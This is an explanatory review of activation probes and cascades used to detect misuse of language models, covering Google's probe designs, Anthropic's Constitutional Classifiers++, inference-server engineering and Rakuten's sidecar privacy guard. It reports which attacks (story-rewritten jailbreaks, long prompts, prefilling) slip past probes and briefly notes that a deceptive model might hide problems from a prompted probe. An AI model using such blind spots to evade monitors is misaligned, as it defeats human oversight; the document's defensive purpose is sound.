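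In the team's tests, each change alone improved the probe, and using both worked best. The combination also beat two alternatives that train on the highest score so far.

It isn't clear whether the same training would improve Google's designs. Kramár and colleagues studied only the text users send and didn't test whether a probe could stop an answer partway through.

### Training over several seeds

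Training starts from random values set by a seed, so a different seed can produce a different probe. The seed makes little difference for a linear probe, because fitting one is a convex problem, but it matters more for attention probes and other designs that contain a small neural network.

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design with 100 random seeds and kept the probe that did best on the validation set. Compared with the median seed, this lowered the weighted error on the test set by 0.8 percentage points on average, although the median reduction was 0.3 points. The choice of design mattered much more. The median seed of the best design had an error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the linear probe with mean pooling.

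The validation set often failed to identify the best seed. One version of the rolling-means probe had an error of 7.6% with its median seed, 4.5% with the seed chosen on the validation set, and 2.2% with the best of the 100 seeds. A developer can't use the test set to find the best seed, because the test would then no longer measure performance on new data. A validation set closer to production traffic might help developers choose a better seed.

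### Google's tests on shifted data

Kramár and colleagues built a test set that differed from the training data by including long prompts, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. To make the long attacks, the team placed a harmful request before, after or within large amounts of code, so a probe couldn't tell them from the harmless prompts by length alone.

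To compare guards on a single number, the team calculated a weighted error:

weighted error = Σ_i (weight_i × error_i) / Σ_i weight_i

Each error_i is the false positive or false negative rate on one dataset. According to the paper, false negative rates have a weight of 5, false positive rates on hard harmless cases 2, and false positive rates on ordinary traffic 50. The last weight is so large because nearly all real traffic is harmless. The team used the same measure on the validation set to choose each probe's threshold.

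The published totals don't match these weights, but they match to within rounding if a false negative rate has a weight of 2 instead of 5. The table below gives the totals as published.

| Guard | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Story attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, EMA | 1.73% | 13.55% | 14.15% | 8.63% |
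| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.76% | 44.78% | 5.35% |
| Max of rolling means (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 35.50% | 2.38% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06% | 0.7% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

The linear probe with mean pooling missed almost every long attack. Its weighted error was still only 6.18%, because misses on long attacks make up a small part of the total. A deployer should look at the separate error rates before relying on a combined figure.

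The attention probe missed most of the long attacks too, and it flagged none of the harmless long prompts. These results contradict Kramár and colleagues' own statement that attention pooling flags too many long prompts. The EMA and MultiMax probes caught nearly all the long attacks but raised many more false alarms. The EMA probe also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

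The max of rolling means probe avoided both problems, so the team selected it for further experiments. Judging by the percentages, it seems to have missed seven of the test's 231 long attacks, while the mean probe missed 229. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. Small differences are less reliable, and the team warns that many of its error estimates are uncertain.

The training settings may also have put the linear probes at a disadvantage. In a separate test on public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe did much worse than a standard linear method from earlier work. They attribute this to training settings they had tuned for larger probes. If the same settings held back the linear probes in the main study, some of the gap in weighted error comes from training rather than pooling. But better settings would be unlikely to make mean pooling work well on prompts of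 hundreds of thousands of tokens.

#### Comparison with prompted language models

In the paper's results table, the rolling-means probe that uses MultiMax pooling at inference has a weighted error of 2.50%. That is worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash (2.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%), and better only than the smallest model, Flash-Lite (3.71%). This contradicts the paper's text, which says the probe outperforms all the language models. Flash would still be ahead with the weights the paper describes, with an error of about 3.1% compared with about 4.2% for the selected probe.

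The probe still performs nearly as well as Flash and costs a tiny fraction as much to run, and its weaknesses are different. It missed 2.41% of the known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.74%. But it missed 42.46% of the attacks rewritten as stories, about twice as many as Flash. The next section describes cascades, which use both a probe and a language model.

#### Training on long prompts

The attention probe did well when its training data included long prompts, which suggests that the design can handle long prompts if trained on them. Including them made training cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the training chips' memory and the team had to keep loading them in pieces.

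Whether training on long prompts is worthwhile depends on how often the developer trains probes. Someone who needs one probe for long documents has to do this only once and may find it acceptable. A team that compares many designs over many seeds would save a lot by using a design that works on long prompts after training on short ones.

Google also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search about 2,500 probe designs. The best design it found used a form of MultiMax and had an error of 2.53%. The paper describes this design as trained only on short prompts, but the search used some long prompts to decide which designs to keep, so its result is weaker evidence that a probe can handle long prompts without long-prompt data.

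#### Checking the test itself

Faulty test code can make a probe look better than it is. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) proposed probing the first few tokens of an answer to catch prefilling, an attack that supplies the start of the model's reply. In November 2026, Mitra reported in an added note that errors in the evaluation code left the empirical results unsupported, including the probe's. The idea might still work, but a deployer would have to test it from scratch.

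### Adding a question or a sparse autoencoder

The probes above use activations that the model produces in its normal work. Tillman and Mossing compared two ways to improve on these probes. In prompted probing, the developer adds a question after the exchange, such as whether it contains violence, and probes the last token before the model would answer. In SAE probing, a sparse autoencoder first turns the activations into features, and the probe uses each feature's highest value anywhere in the text.

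They tested these methods on harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. They measured AUROC, the probability that a guard scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect guard has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Prompted probing needed the least training data. With plenty of examples, SAE probing did about as well, and both could beat asking the model directly and comparing its scores for "Yes" and "No". Combining the two methods added little.

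Prompted probing also generalized better to new kinds of data. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English and tested them on other languages, and trained probes on single messages and tested them on conversations. Prompted probing did as well as or better than an ordinary last-token probe in all four comparisons, while SAE probing sometimes did worse than the ordinary probe in two of them.

The cost of each method falls at a different stage. Prompted probing needs a second pass through the exchange, because Tillman and Mossing put the text into a new format before adding the question. If the question comes only at the end, one pass over the text can serve many questions. SAE probing avoids the second pass, but someone has to train the autoencoder first. Theirs had about half a million features and trained on more than 140 billion tokens. (Rakuten's use of an SAE appears in the section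 on sidecar models.)

A deployer that combines token scores well may not need either method. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues added a question to the end of the original prompt, which let them reuse most of the computation. This worked about as well as their EMA probe, but by their illustrative figures it added 3% to the guarded model's computation, compared with 0.1% for the EMA probe. Tillman and Mossing didn't test EMA or attention pooling, so their results show only that a question improves on a simpler probe.

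Tillman and Mossing also found that taking a maximum made probes on ordinary activations worse. This doesn't contradict the Google results, because Tillman and Mossing took the maximum of each entry in the activation vector across tokens before scoring, which can mix numbers from unrelated tokens. MultiMax scores each token first and then takes the highest score. Taking the maximum first makes more sense with an SAE, because each feature is supposed to represent something recognisable and its maximum shows whether it appeared anywhere.

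These comparisons have limits for choosing a production guard. AUROC covers every threshold, including many that would produce far too many false alarms. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead used a version of AUROC that concentrates on false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Tillman and Mossing also say that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model, trained on more data, matched or slightly beat their best methods for harassment and violence. They see more use for probes in detecting misbehaviour by the model itself. They warn that even there, a model that had learned to deceive might respond to the added question by hiding the problem, a risk that ordinary probes avoid.

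### Comparing new prompts with stored examples

A nearest-neighbour guard needs no training. The developer stores the activations of some labelled prompts, and the guard checks which of them a new prompt most resembles. One such guard, KNNGuard, stores 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts for each task. It takes the last token's activation at nine layers and finds the 13 closest stored prompts at each one. The score for a layer is

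s = Σ_i (y_i / d_i) / Σ_i (1 / d_i)

where d_i is the distance to stored prompt i, and y_i is 1 if that prompt belongs to the rejected group and 0 if not. Closer prompts therefore count more. The guard averages the layers, giving more weight to those that separate the two groups well. It then combines the result with a similar comparison that uses a small text-embedding model, which converts text into a vector.

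Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested kNNGuard on two open models with about 4 billion weights. On harmful content, the AUROC of the guard's activation part fell from 0.742 for prompts of up to 256 tokens to 0.554 for prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. For detecting answers that a source document doesn't support, it fell from 0.994 to 0.556, close to chance.

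Ronchetti gives three reasons. Activations shift as a prompt gets longer, so a long prompt no longer resembles the short stored ones. A single vector for the last token can fail to capture a short harmful passage in a long text, much as mean pooling does. The embedding model also processes only the first 256 tokens, which cut off the question and answer in every long prompt in the tests on unsupported answers.

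For harmful content, the shift in activations seems to matter most. Using longer stored prompts for longer inputs raised the AUROC from 0.554 to 0.722. Taking a score every 256 tokens and averaging the two highest raised it to 0.828. The idea that a short passage gets lost is less convincing because Ronchetti found signs of the harmful topic at the beginning, middle and end of the long prompts.

The fixes helped less with unsupported answers, where the AUROC on long prompts reached only 0.607. Subject and style may also have contributed to the original fall, because the short stored prompts all came from one of the six collections in the test data and longer prompts could differ from them in both.

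This method is attractive mainly because a developer with 100 labelled prompts can start at once and change the policy by replacing them. But even at an AUROC of 0.828, a randomly chosen harmless prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmful one about 17% of the time. A deployer could use such a guard to find examples for training a better probe, but shouldn't let it block answers without much stronger results on the deployer's own traffic.

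## Deploying a probe inside the served model

A company that runs a language model on its own machines can attach a probe to it, whether the company built the model or downloaded the weights. The hard parts are getting activations out of software built to produce text as fast as possible, and deciding what should happen when the probe's score is high.

### Reading activations from an inference server

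Companies usually serve large models through an inference engine, a program that handles many requests at once and keeps the graphics processors (GPUs) busy. vLLM and SGLang are two leading open-source engines. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company modified SGLang to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights, and how the engine's optimisations interfere with this.

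The engine merges tokens from unrelated requests into one long list, so the probe's code has to work out which activation belongs to which user. It also splits long prompts into chunks, whose activations arrive separately. Goodfire ran the model across eight GPUs, each of which at times holds only part of a layer's result. To get complete vectors, it read the activations just after the GPUs combined their results.

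CUDA graphs are the biggest obstacle for a guard that scores answers as the model generates them. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the engine replays for each new token. Developers normally read activations with a forward hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen layer produces its output. The hook doesn't run when the engine replays a graph, so the operator has to turn graphs off.

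*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) includes a short vLLM script that hooks layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and saves the last of that layer's activation vectors. This works for one request at a time, but on a busy server the last vector may belong to a different request.

Turning graphs off can slow generation considerably. With *ProbeX*, an open-source project that runs probes on live servers, the time per output token rose by 194% on vLLM and 76% on SGLang when requests were handled one at a time. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in published in a UK government code repository, also uses hooks, but it was only about 20% slower than plain vLLM in its developers' test. That test timed 1,000 completions from a 30-billion-weight model, and the engine could process many of them together. The fixed time needed to launch each GPU operation matters less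 when the operation handles many requests, which probably explains much of the difference.

The solution is to make reading the activations part of the graph. ProbeX adds an operation that copies a layer's activations to a fixed place in GPU memory. The engine records this operation with the others and replays it for every token, and the project measured almost no extra delay. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang et al., 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that takes the same approach and works with vLLM's ordinary server. The paper reports a small overhead but gives no figure. Both projects tested their own code, so an operator should measure the delay on its own hardware.

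vLLM also has a built-in way to extract activations, which Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, says arrived in version 0.18.0. It reuses the machinery for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them. Some draft models take the large model's activations as input, so vLLM could already move activations between models. The new feature sends them to a dummy draft model, which stores them so that another component can write them to a file.

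Saving hidden states to files is useful for collecting training data but awkward for a live guard. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, the server returns the file's location with the model's output, and the operator has to stop the engine from splitting long prompts into chunks. The files are also large. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that the hidden states from four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 268 megabytes for a text of about 8,000 tokens.

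A guard doesn't need to export any of this, because the server can compute the probe's score on the GPU and pass on only one number per token. For the same text, the scores would take up about 33 kilobytes.

Other engines offer similar features. SGLang's *Model Hooks* explains how to attach forward hooks through the server's settings, and Modular's *ReturnHiddenStates* lists options for returning the last token's activations or every token's. With any of these features, the operator still has to add the probe, the threshold and the response to a flag.

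#### What prefix caching hides

Engines use prefix caching to reuse results for text they have already processed. If thousands of requests begin with the same instructions, the engine processes those instructions once. It produces no new activations for the cached tokens, so the probe has nothing to read there. A user commenting on SGLang's *fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect* (2025) reported that sending the same prompt repeatedly returned activations for a single token.

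ProbeX found that caching did not affect a probe on the last token of the prompt, because the engine always recomputes that token. Probes that read the rest of the prompt lost 94.4% of their coverage in a test where requests began with the same text. Forcing the engine to recompute everything restored the coverage but cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2.

Storing the probe's running score with the cached text might fix this with less computation. Later text doesn't affect a token's activations, so the same opening should give nearly the same score every time. This would also help in long conversations, where the engine reuses its results for earlier messages. The operator would have to clear the stored scores whenever it changed the probe.

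Small numerical differences are less of a concern. The same model's activations can vary slightly with how many requests the engine processes together and how precisely it stores numbers. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes and found that, for a fixed prompt, a probe trained under one batch size and precision works under another.

### Scoring an answer and acting on a flag

The model processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, so the server can score the prompt and refuse before the user sees any output. If it doesn't refuse, it scores the answer token by token.

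The model computes each token's activations during the forward pass that chooses the next token. A server that holds each token back until that pass ends can therefore withhold any token the probe flags, while delaying the output by only one token. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that a standalone classifier adds at least one forward pass of its own to the delay.

When the score crosses the threshold, the server can stop the answer, run a second classifier, or record the exchange for review. Stopping the answer protects best against a real attack, but it is also the most annoying response to a false alarm. While a second classifier runs, the server must either pause the answer or keep generating without showing the new text, so some harmless users have to wait.

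Some users will regularly trigger a guard for legitimate reasons. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's safety classifiers may interrupt work such as malware analysis, and that approved security professionals can get access with less blocking. By default, the programme requires human review of automated flags. Amazon's Bedrock platform doesn't support such review yet, so only certain customers can join the programme there. An operator that plans to make exceptions therefore needs reviewers for flags and a way to identify users.

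### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap classifier on all traffic and sends only some exchanges to a more expensive one. Its cost is

total = first stage + f × second stage

where f is the fraction of traffic that reaches the second stage. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues count only harmless traffic when they calculate f, because harmful requests are normally a negligible share of the total.

Their 2025 study used a classifier as large as the guarded model for the second stage. By their illustrative figures, an EMA probe adds 0.1% to the guarded model's computation. If the probe sends 5% of traffic to the second stage, the cascade adds 0.1% + 0.05 × 100%, or 5.1%. If a small text classifier that adds 2% replaced the probe, the total would be 7%. The probe uses so little computation that the cascade's total depends almost entirely on f, the fraction of traffic sent to the second stage.

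The study also tested a first-stage classifier intermediate between a probe and a full classifier. The team gave the model a second copy of its final layer and retrained only that copy to complete a question about the prompt with "harmful" or "not". The classifier uses all the served model's earlier layers without changing the model's answers. It used about 4.25% as much computation as the model and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that used 25%. Retraining two to 16 layers instead of one gave no clear further improvement.

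The retrained layer did much worse on examples like its training data than separate classifiers that performed equally well on the test set. The team suggests that a classifier built on a larger model generalises better to unfamiliar examples. A developer who compared the options only on familiar data would have rejected the retrained layer.

As first stages, the EMA probe and the retrained layer each cut the cost more than tenfold without much loss in accuracy. To achieve that saving, the probe can pass at most 9.9% of traffic to the next stage, while the retrained layer, which costs more to run, can pass only about 5.7%. The team withheld the real costs for commercial reasons, so another developer would need to use its own figures in the formula.

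#### How a weaker first stage can improve accuracy

Some of the cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. A cascade can do this because it flags an exchange only if the first stage sends it on and the large classifier then flags it. Suppose the large classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges, and the first stage sends on 10% of harmless exchanges and 99% of harmful ones. If the two stages make independent errors, the first stage removes nine tenths of the false alarms, and the final false positive rate is 0.1%. If both tend to misjudge the same harmless exchanges, the rate stays close to 1%. In either case, 1% of harmful exchanges never reach the large classifier.

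An attack that fools the first stage never reaches the stronger classifier. An operator can check for such misses by sending a small random sample of low-scoring traffic to the second stage. Sampling 0.5% of that traffic would add about 0.005 to f.

#### Deferring only uncertain cases

Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds in their tests on Gemini. The system passes an exchange if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is at or above the upper one. It sends an exchange to a prompted language model only if the score falls between the two.

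No single threshold classified all six invented exchanges in the first section correctly, because the harmless exchange C scored 0.60 and the harmful exchange B only 0.45. With two thresholds, 0.4 and 0.8, the probe flags A, which scored 0.88, passes D, E and F, and sends only B and C to the language model. If the language model judges both correctly, the system gets all six right.

A cascade that deferred 8% of cases from a probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either alone. The paper also reports that such a cascade can beat Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost. These figures probably describe different settings, since deferring 8% of equally long prompts would cost about one twelfth as much as running Flash on all of them. If prompt lengths vary, an operator should calculate the deferred fraction f as a share of tokens, because a few very long prompts can account for most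 of the cost.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Error bars overlap for most cascade settings, and the team plotted test results for many thresholds, so the best one may do worse on new traffic. Deferring more cases also stopped helping after a certain point. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost level, even though the team didn't count the cost of Pro's reasoning.

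The upper threshold saves money only on exchanges that the probe scores very high, which should be rare in ordinary traffic. It also means that the system blocks some users based on the probe's score alone. A deployer worried about false positives could remove the upper threshold and run a second check on every high-scoring exchange, as Anthropic does.

### Anthropic's production system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a guard for Claude Sonnet 4.5 against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. A linear probe on the model's activations scores every exchange during generation. If the score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then combines the two scores:

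z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is a score before the sigmoid, so it can be any positive or negative number. Suppose the probe gives an exchange 2.0 (0.88 after the sigmoid) and the text classifier gives it −3.0 (0.05 after the sigmoid). The final z is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, or 0.44 after the sigmoid. With a threshold of 0.5, the exchange would not be flagged, because the classifier's negative score outweighs the probe's positive one.

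In the December 2025 shadow deployment, about 5.5% of traffic was escalated and 0.05% would have been refused, or roughly one in 110 escalated exchanges. Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low and catch more attacks because most of its false alarms lead only to a second check.

The team compared this system with three others. The "last generation" system uses separate classifiers for prompts and answers. The "exchange classifier" evaluates each answer together with its prompt. The "two-stage cascade" uses a small text classifier to select exchanges for a larger one to check.

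| System | Guard's compute, relative to last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found / attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

#### Where the savings come from

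The 3.5% is a share of the last-generation guard's computation, not of Claude's. The original Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7% to the computation of the model they guarded. If the last-generation guard added about as much, the new one adds a little under 1%.

The cost formula explains most of the improvement. In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic, so the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. A probe uses almost no compute, so the new system's total is about 0.055, a nearly eightfold reduction that is in line with the figures in the table.

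The refusal rate improved less than the paper's headline comparison suggests. The paper compares a rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original system in 2025, but the team's last-generation system refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The version with the probe also refused slightly more than the two text-only systems that came just before it.

#### How strong the red-teaming evidence is

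The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Outside testers found one such vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, after 30 hours of work. This was the lowest rate of the four systems, but the counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence.

If the new system had the same underlying vulnerability rate as the two-stage cascade, testers would find one vulnerability or none about 48% of the time. At the last-generation rate, that would happen about 12% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, although testers learn from their failures. The team also changed the test questions and payments between some rounds, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

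The results are therefore good evidence that the probe greatly reduced the guard's compute without an obvious loss of protection, but weaker evidence that it made the guard more robust. Whether a universal jailbreak is found also depends on who is testing. The bounty programme found none for the two-stage cascade either, but expert testers outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

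### Why a probe and a text classifier work better together

Combining two classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, Anthropic's researchers found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the text classifier's let through fewer attacks than using either alone. Combining two text classifiers helped much less, although it used more compute.

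A simple formula shows why. Suppose each guard's score contains an error with variance σ², and the errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

If ρ is 0.9, averaging reduces the variance by only 5%. If ρ is 0.3, it reduces it by 35%.

The probe and the text classifiers were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from how they process an exchange. The probe applies a simple rule to the activations of the larger model that is writing the answer. The text classifier is a smaller model, but training can adjust all its layers to the task. The smaller model might misclassify an unusual prompt whose meaning the larger one still represents clearly. But a harmless biology question might resemble a harmful one in the larger model's activations, and the text classifier may be better at telling them apart.

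The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test set, which makes the result look slightly better than it would on new data. This is a minor problem because equal weights did almost as well. A developer without enough data to tune the weights could start with a plain average if the two scores are on similar scales.

In the same tests, a cascade of the probe and the text classifier beat the text classifier alone while using about one hundredth of the compute. In production, the guard escalates 5.5% of traffic, which reduces compute only about 18-fold compared with running the text classifier on everything. Anthropic seems to have given up some of the possible savings so that more exchanges get a second check, which makes sense when attackers can adapt to the probe.

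### What the providers have deployed

Anthropic also released probes against cyber misuse with Claude Opus 4.6, six of them according to Cyber Security News. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities*, reported that Anthropic was expanding its ability to block malicious traffic and expected this to cause problems for some legitimate researchers.

By October 2026, Anthropic's help page for security professionals described classifiers that interrupt some cyber work. The page doesn't specify whether these are the probes, text classifiers or a combination. It also doesn't give false positive rates, which a security firm would need to predict how often the classifiers will interrupt its staff. The firm can't estimate those rates from the published results for Sonnet 4.5, because those results concern weapons of mass destruction, and ordinary security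 work resembles an attack much more closely than ordinary chemistry resembles weapons work.

Kramár and colleagues at Google publish detailed error rates for many probe designs, but little about the probes deployed in Gemini. They don't report which design Google chose, what happens when a probe flags a prompt, or how often that happens on live traffic. Their experiments cover only prompts, so they don't show whether Google also scores the model's answers.

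OpenAI has used a cascade to detect biological misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* quotes a 2025 OpenAI document that describes the first tier as a fast classifier that checks whether content relates to biology, followed by a more expensive check only when necessary. The quote doesn't specify whether the first tier reads text or activations. This cascade divides the work differently from Anthropic's. A topic filter sends every biology student's question to the second stage, while a probe trained on attacks is meant to let most of those questions through. The topic filter costs more to run on a service with many scientists, but to get past it an attacker has to hide that the content is about biology at all.

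## Running an open-weight model beside a closed one

A company that rents a closed model can still use activation probes if it runs a sidecar, an open-weight model that processes the same text. The sidecar doesn't write anything for the user, so the company pays to run it solely to get activations for the probes.

### The procedure

The deployer first chooses a sidecar model and a layer to probe. The sidecar can stop running at that layer because the probe doesn't use any later ones. Probing an early layer therefore saves compute, which makes it attractive even if probing a later layer is slightly more accurate.

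Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, gives a rule for this trade-off. The study, from Microsoft, concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text meant to override the developer's instructions. Narendra measured each layer's accuracy on data sources left out of training, then took the shallowest layer within half a percentage point of the best:

L* = min{L : accuracy(L) ≥ best accuracy − 0.005}

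Suppose accuracy is 90.0% at layer 12, 92.8% at layer 16, 93.1% at layer 20 and 92.9% at layer 24. The cut-off is 92.6%, so the rule picks layer 16. Compared with always using the most accurate layer, the rule reduced the average delay from 76.6 to 68.2 milliseconds in Narendra's tests and lowered accuracy by only 0.11 percentage points.

The deployer then puts the user's message and the closed model's reply into the sidecar's chat format, as if the sidecar had written the reply. The format must be the same in training and production, since changing it changes the activations. The sidecar also splits text into tokens differently from the closed model, so an application that masks individual words has to record which characters each sidecar token covers.

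No user sees the open-weight model's output, so the deployer can add a question after the text being classified. Tillman and Mossing found that adding one helped probes on unfamiliar data. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests adding instructions after the user's message, using a copy of the model's cached state. The guard reads the activations once and discards the copy. With this method, several questions could share one pass through the text.

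Long texts need to be split into chunks. Goodfire's system for Rakuten uses chunks of up to 128 tokens. In its tests, neighbouring chunks overlapped by 32 tokens, so any name or address of up to 32 tokens falls entirely within at least one chunk. According to Goodfire, short chunks also help because activations grow larger as the preceding text gets longer, which can cause errors in a probe trained on short examples.

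Short chunks suit personal data, because a phone number is recognizable without much context. They work poorly when the harm depends on the whole exchange. A list of quantities and temperatures could come from a recipe or from instructions for an explosive, and the user's question might be 1,000 tokens earlier. In such cases, a deployer could use much longer chunks or repeat the user's latest message at the start of every chunk.

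The probe scores each token, and the application combines the scores if it needs one verdict for the exchange. The application can then mask the flagged words, block the message, send the exchange to a stronger classifier or record it for review. The deployer also has to decide whether the product will run without the probe or go offline when the sidecar is down.

### Four places in the request path

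The sidecar can check a message before or during the application's call to the closed model, check the reply as it arrives, or check the finished exchange later.

| Position | Added delay | Protection | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | Time to score the message | A flagged message never reaches the provider | The reply goes unchecked |
| In parallel with the call | Usually none | The user never sees a reply to a flagged message | The provider already has the message |
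| On a held-back stream | Time to collect and score the first piece of the reply | The user never sees a flagged piece | Earlier pieces may already be on screen |
| After the fact | None | The deployer can investigate and restrict accounts | The user has already seen the reply |

Suppose the sidecar takes 60 milliseconds to score a message and the closed model takes 500 milliseconds to start replying. Checking the message before calling the closed model delays the reply by 60 milliseconds, but starting both at the same time adds no delay, because the sidecar finishes 440 milliseconds before the first token of the reply arrives.

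Suppose the application holds back the stream in pieces of 32 tokens, which take 640 milliseconds to arrive, and the sidecar needs 30 milliseconds to score each piece. The user then waits an extra 670 milliseconds for the first words. The delay doesn't accumulate, because the sidecar scores one piece while the next is arriving. Holding back a whole 500-token reply would take 10 seconds, which is probably too long for a chat but may be acceptable for an email that nobody is waiting for.

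The assumed 60 milliseconds is realistic. Narendra tested probes on four guard models (language models fine-tuned to give safety verdicts), each with about 7 to 9 billion weights. For an input of 1,024 tokens on one A100 GPU, a probe partway through the model took 49 to 87 milliseconds, while the models took 171 to 365 milliseconds to write out their own verdicts.

Most of that improvement comes from not generating text. With Llama Guard 3, reaching layer 16 took 49 milliseconds and reaching layer 20 took 61, or about 3 milliseconds per layer. At that rate, running all 32 layers would take about 96 milliseconds, while producing the written verdict took 172. By this estimate, skipping the verdict accounted for about 60% of the time saved, and stopping early accounted for the rest. A fine-tuned classifier that outputs a score instead of words would also get most of the benefit.

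These delays matter more for agents, which may need a check on every web page or tool result. With ShieldGemma, the slowest of the four models, 20 checks in a row would take about 7.3 seconds using written verdicts and 1.7 seconds using a probe.

A parallel check is less suitable for an agent unless the application holds every action until the check finishes. Otherwise the agent might send an email before the sidecar has flagged the instruction that prompted it. A parallel check also can't keep confidential text from the provider, and the deployer pays for a call whose result it may discard.

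A deployer can run checks at more than one point. For example, it could mask personal data before calling the closed model, then hold back the streamed reply while scoring it. Checking after the reply has been delivered suits a shadow deployment of a new probe, and the deployer can run those checks when GPUs are cheap.

### Rakuten's guard against leaking personal data

Rakuten's deployment is a detailed example of a sidecar in production. According to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, the aim was to stop customers' personal information from reaching outside model providers. The guard therefore has to act before the outside model is called. All the results below come from Goodfire, which sells interpretability services, and its co-authors at Rakuten.

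The sidecar model is Llama 3.1 8B. For each token, Goodfire takes the activations after layer 12 and passes them through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 32,768 features, eight times the width of the activation vector. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then labels the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. Goodfire trained the SAE on unlabelled English and Japanese web text.

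The team couldn't train on customers' real data for privacy reasons, so a language model generated the training examples. The tests used three sets of English and Japanese text: synthetic messages like the training data, a mixture that included synthetic messages closer to Rakuten's traffic, and real production messages. The real messages varied more in format and length than the synthetic ones and contained a different mix of personal data.

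Goodfire reports results for whole items, such as a complete address. An exact match requires the guard to find exactly where an item begins and ends. A partial match requires it to flag at least half of the item's tokens, even if it assigns them the wrong category.

The SAE probe outperformed probes on the raw activations, and its advantage was especially clear on the real messages. It achieved an F1 score of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to do the task. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are personal data, with recall, the share of personal data that the guard finds:

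F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The comparison shows that Llama's activations contain much more usable information than its prompted answers reveal. However, the probe had training examples for this task and the prompted model didn't, so a probe may not be the only way to get good results.

Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, as a text classifier on the same task. It performed as well as the SAE probe on exact matches and better on partial ones. Partial matches matter for a privacy guard because an item without even a partial match is left mostly or entirely exposed. On these results alone, DeBERTa would have been the better choice for this task.

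The probe compares more favourably with large prompted models. Goodfire estimates that it cost about a tenth as much as GPT-5 Mini and a five-hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.1, for comparable performance. Its customer page puts the saving at 15 to 500 times rather than 10 to 500. A deployer that checks every message with a large model could save a lot by switching to a sidecar, though it could save even more with a small fine-tuned classifier.

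### Why the SAE probe won

Goodfire was surprised that SAE features beat raw activations. It cites earlier work by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which SAE features usually brought no improvement, and two other earlier studies in which they generalised worse to new kinds of data.

Goodfire offers four possible explanations. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies. Its SAE had eight features for each entry in the activation vector, while most earlier ones had 32. A larger SAE can split one concept into many narrow features. The Rakuten task requires a label for each token, whereas two of the earlier studies classified whole prompts. Much of the data was also in Japanese, a language Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support.

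The Japanese explanation has some direct support. On data like the training set, SAE probes did better in Japanese and in the mixed-language setting, but not in English alone. The SAE had also processed a large amount of unlabelled Japanese text, so its features may have helped the classifier with Japanese that its synthetic examples didn't cover.

The evidence on SAE size is less clear. Goodfire's separate Japanese SAE had 32 features per activation entry, like the earlier ones, and its probe still performed best. However, that test didn't involve a shift to real data, where Goodfire expects a large SAE to do worst.

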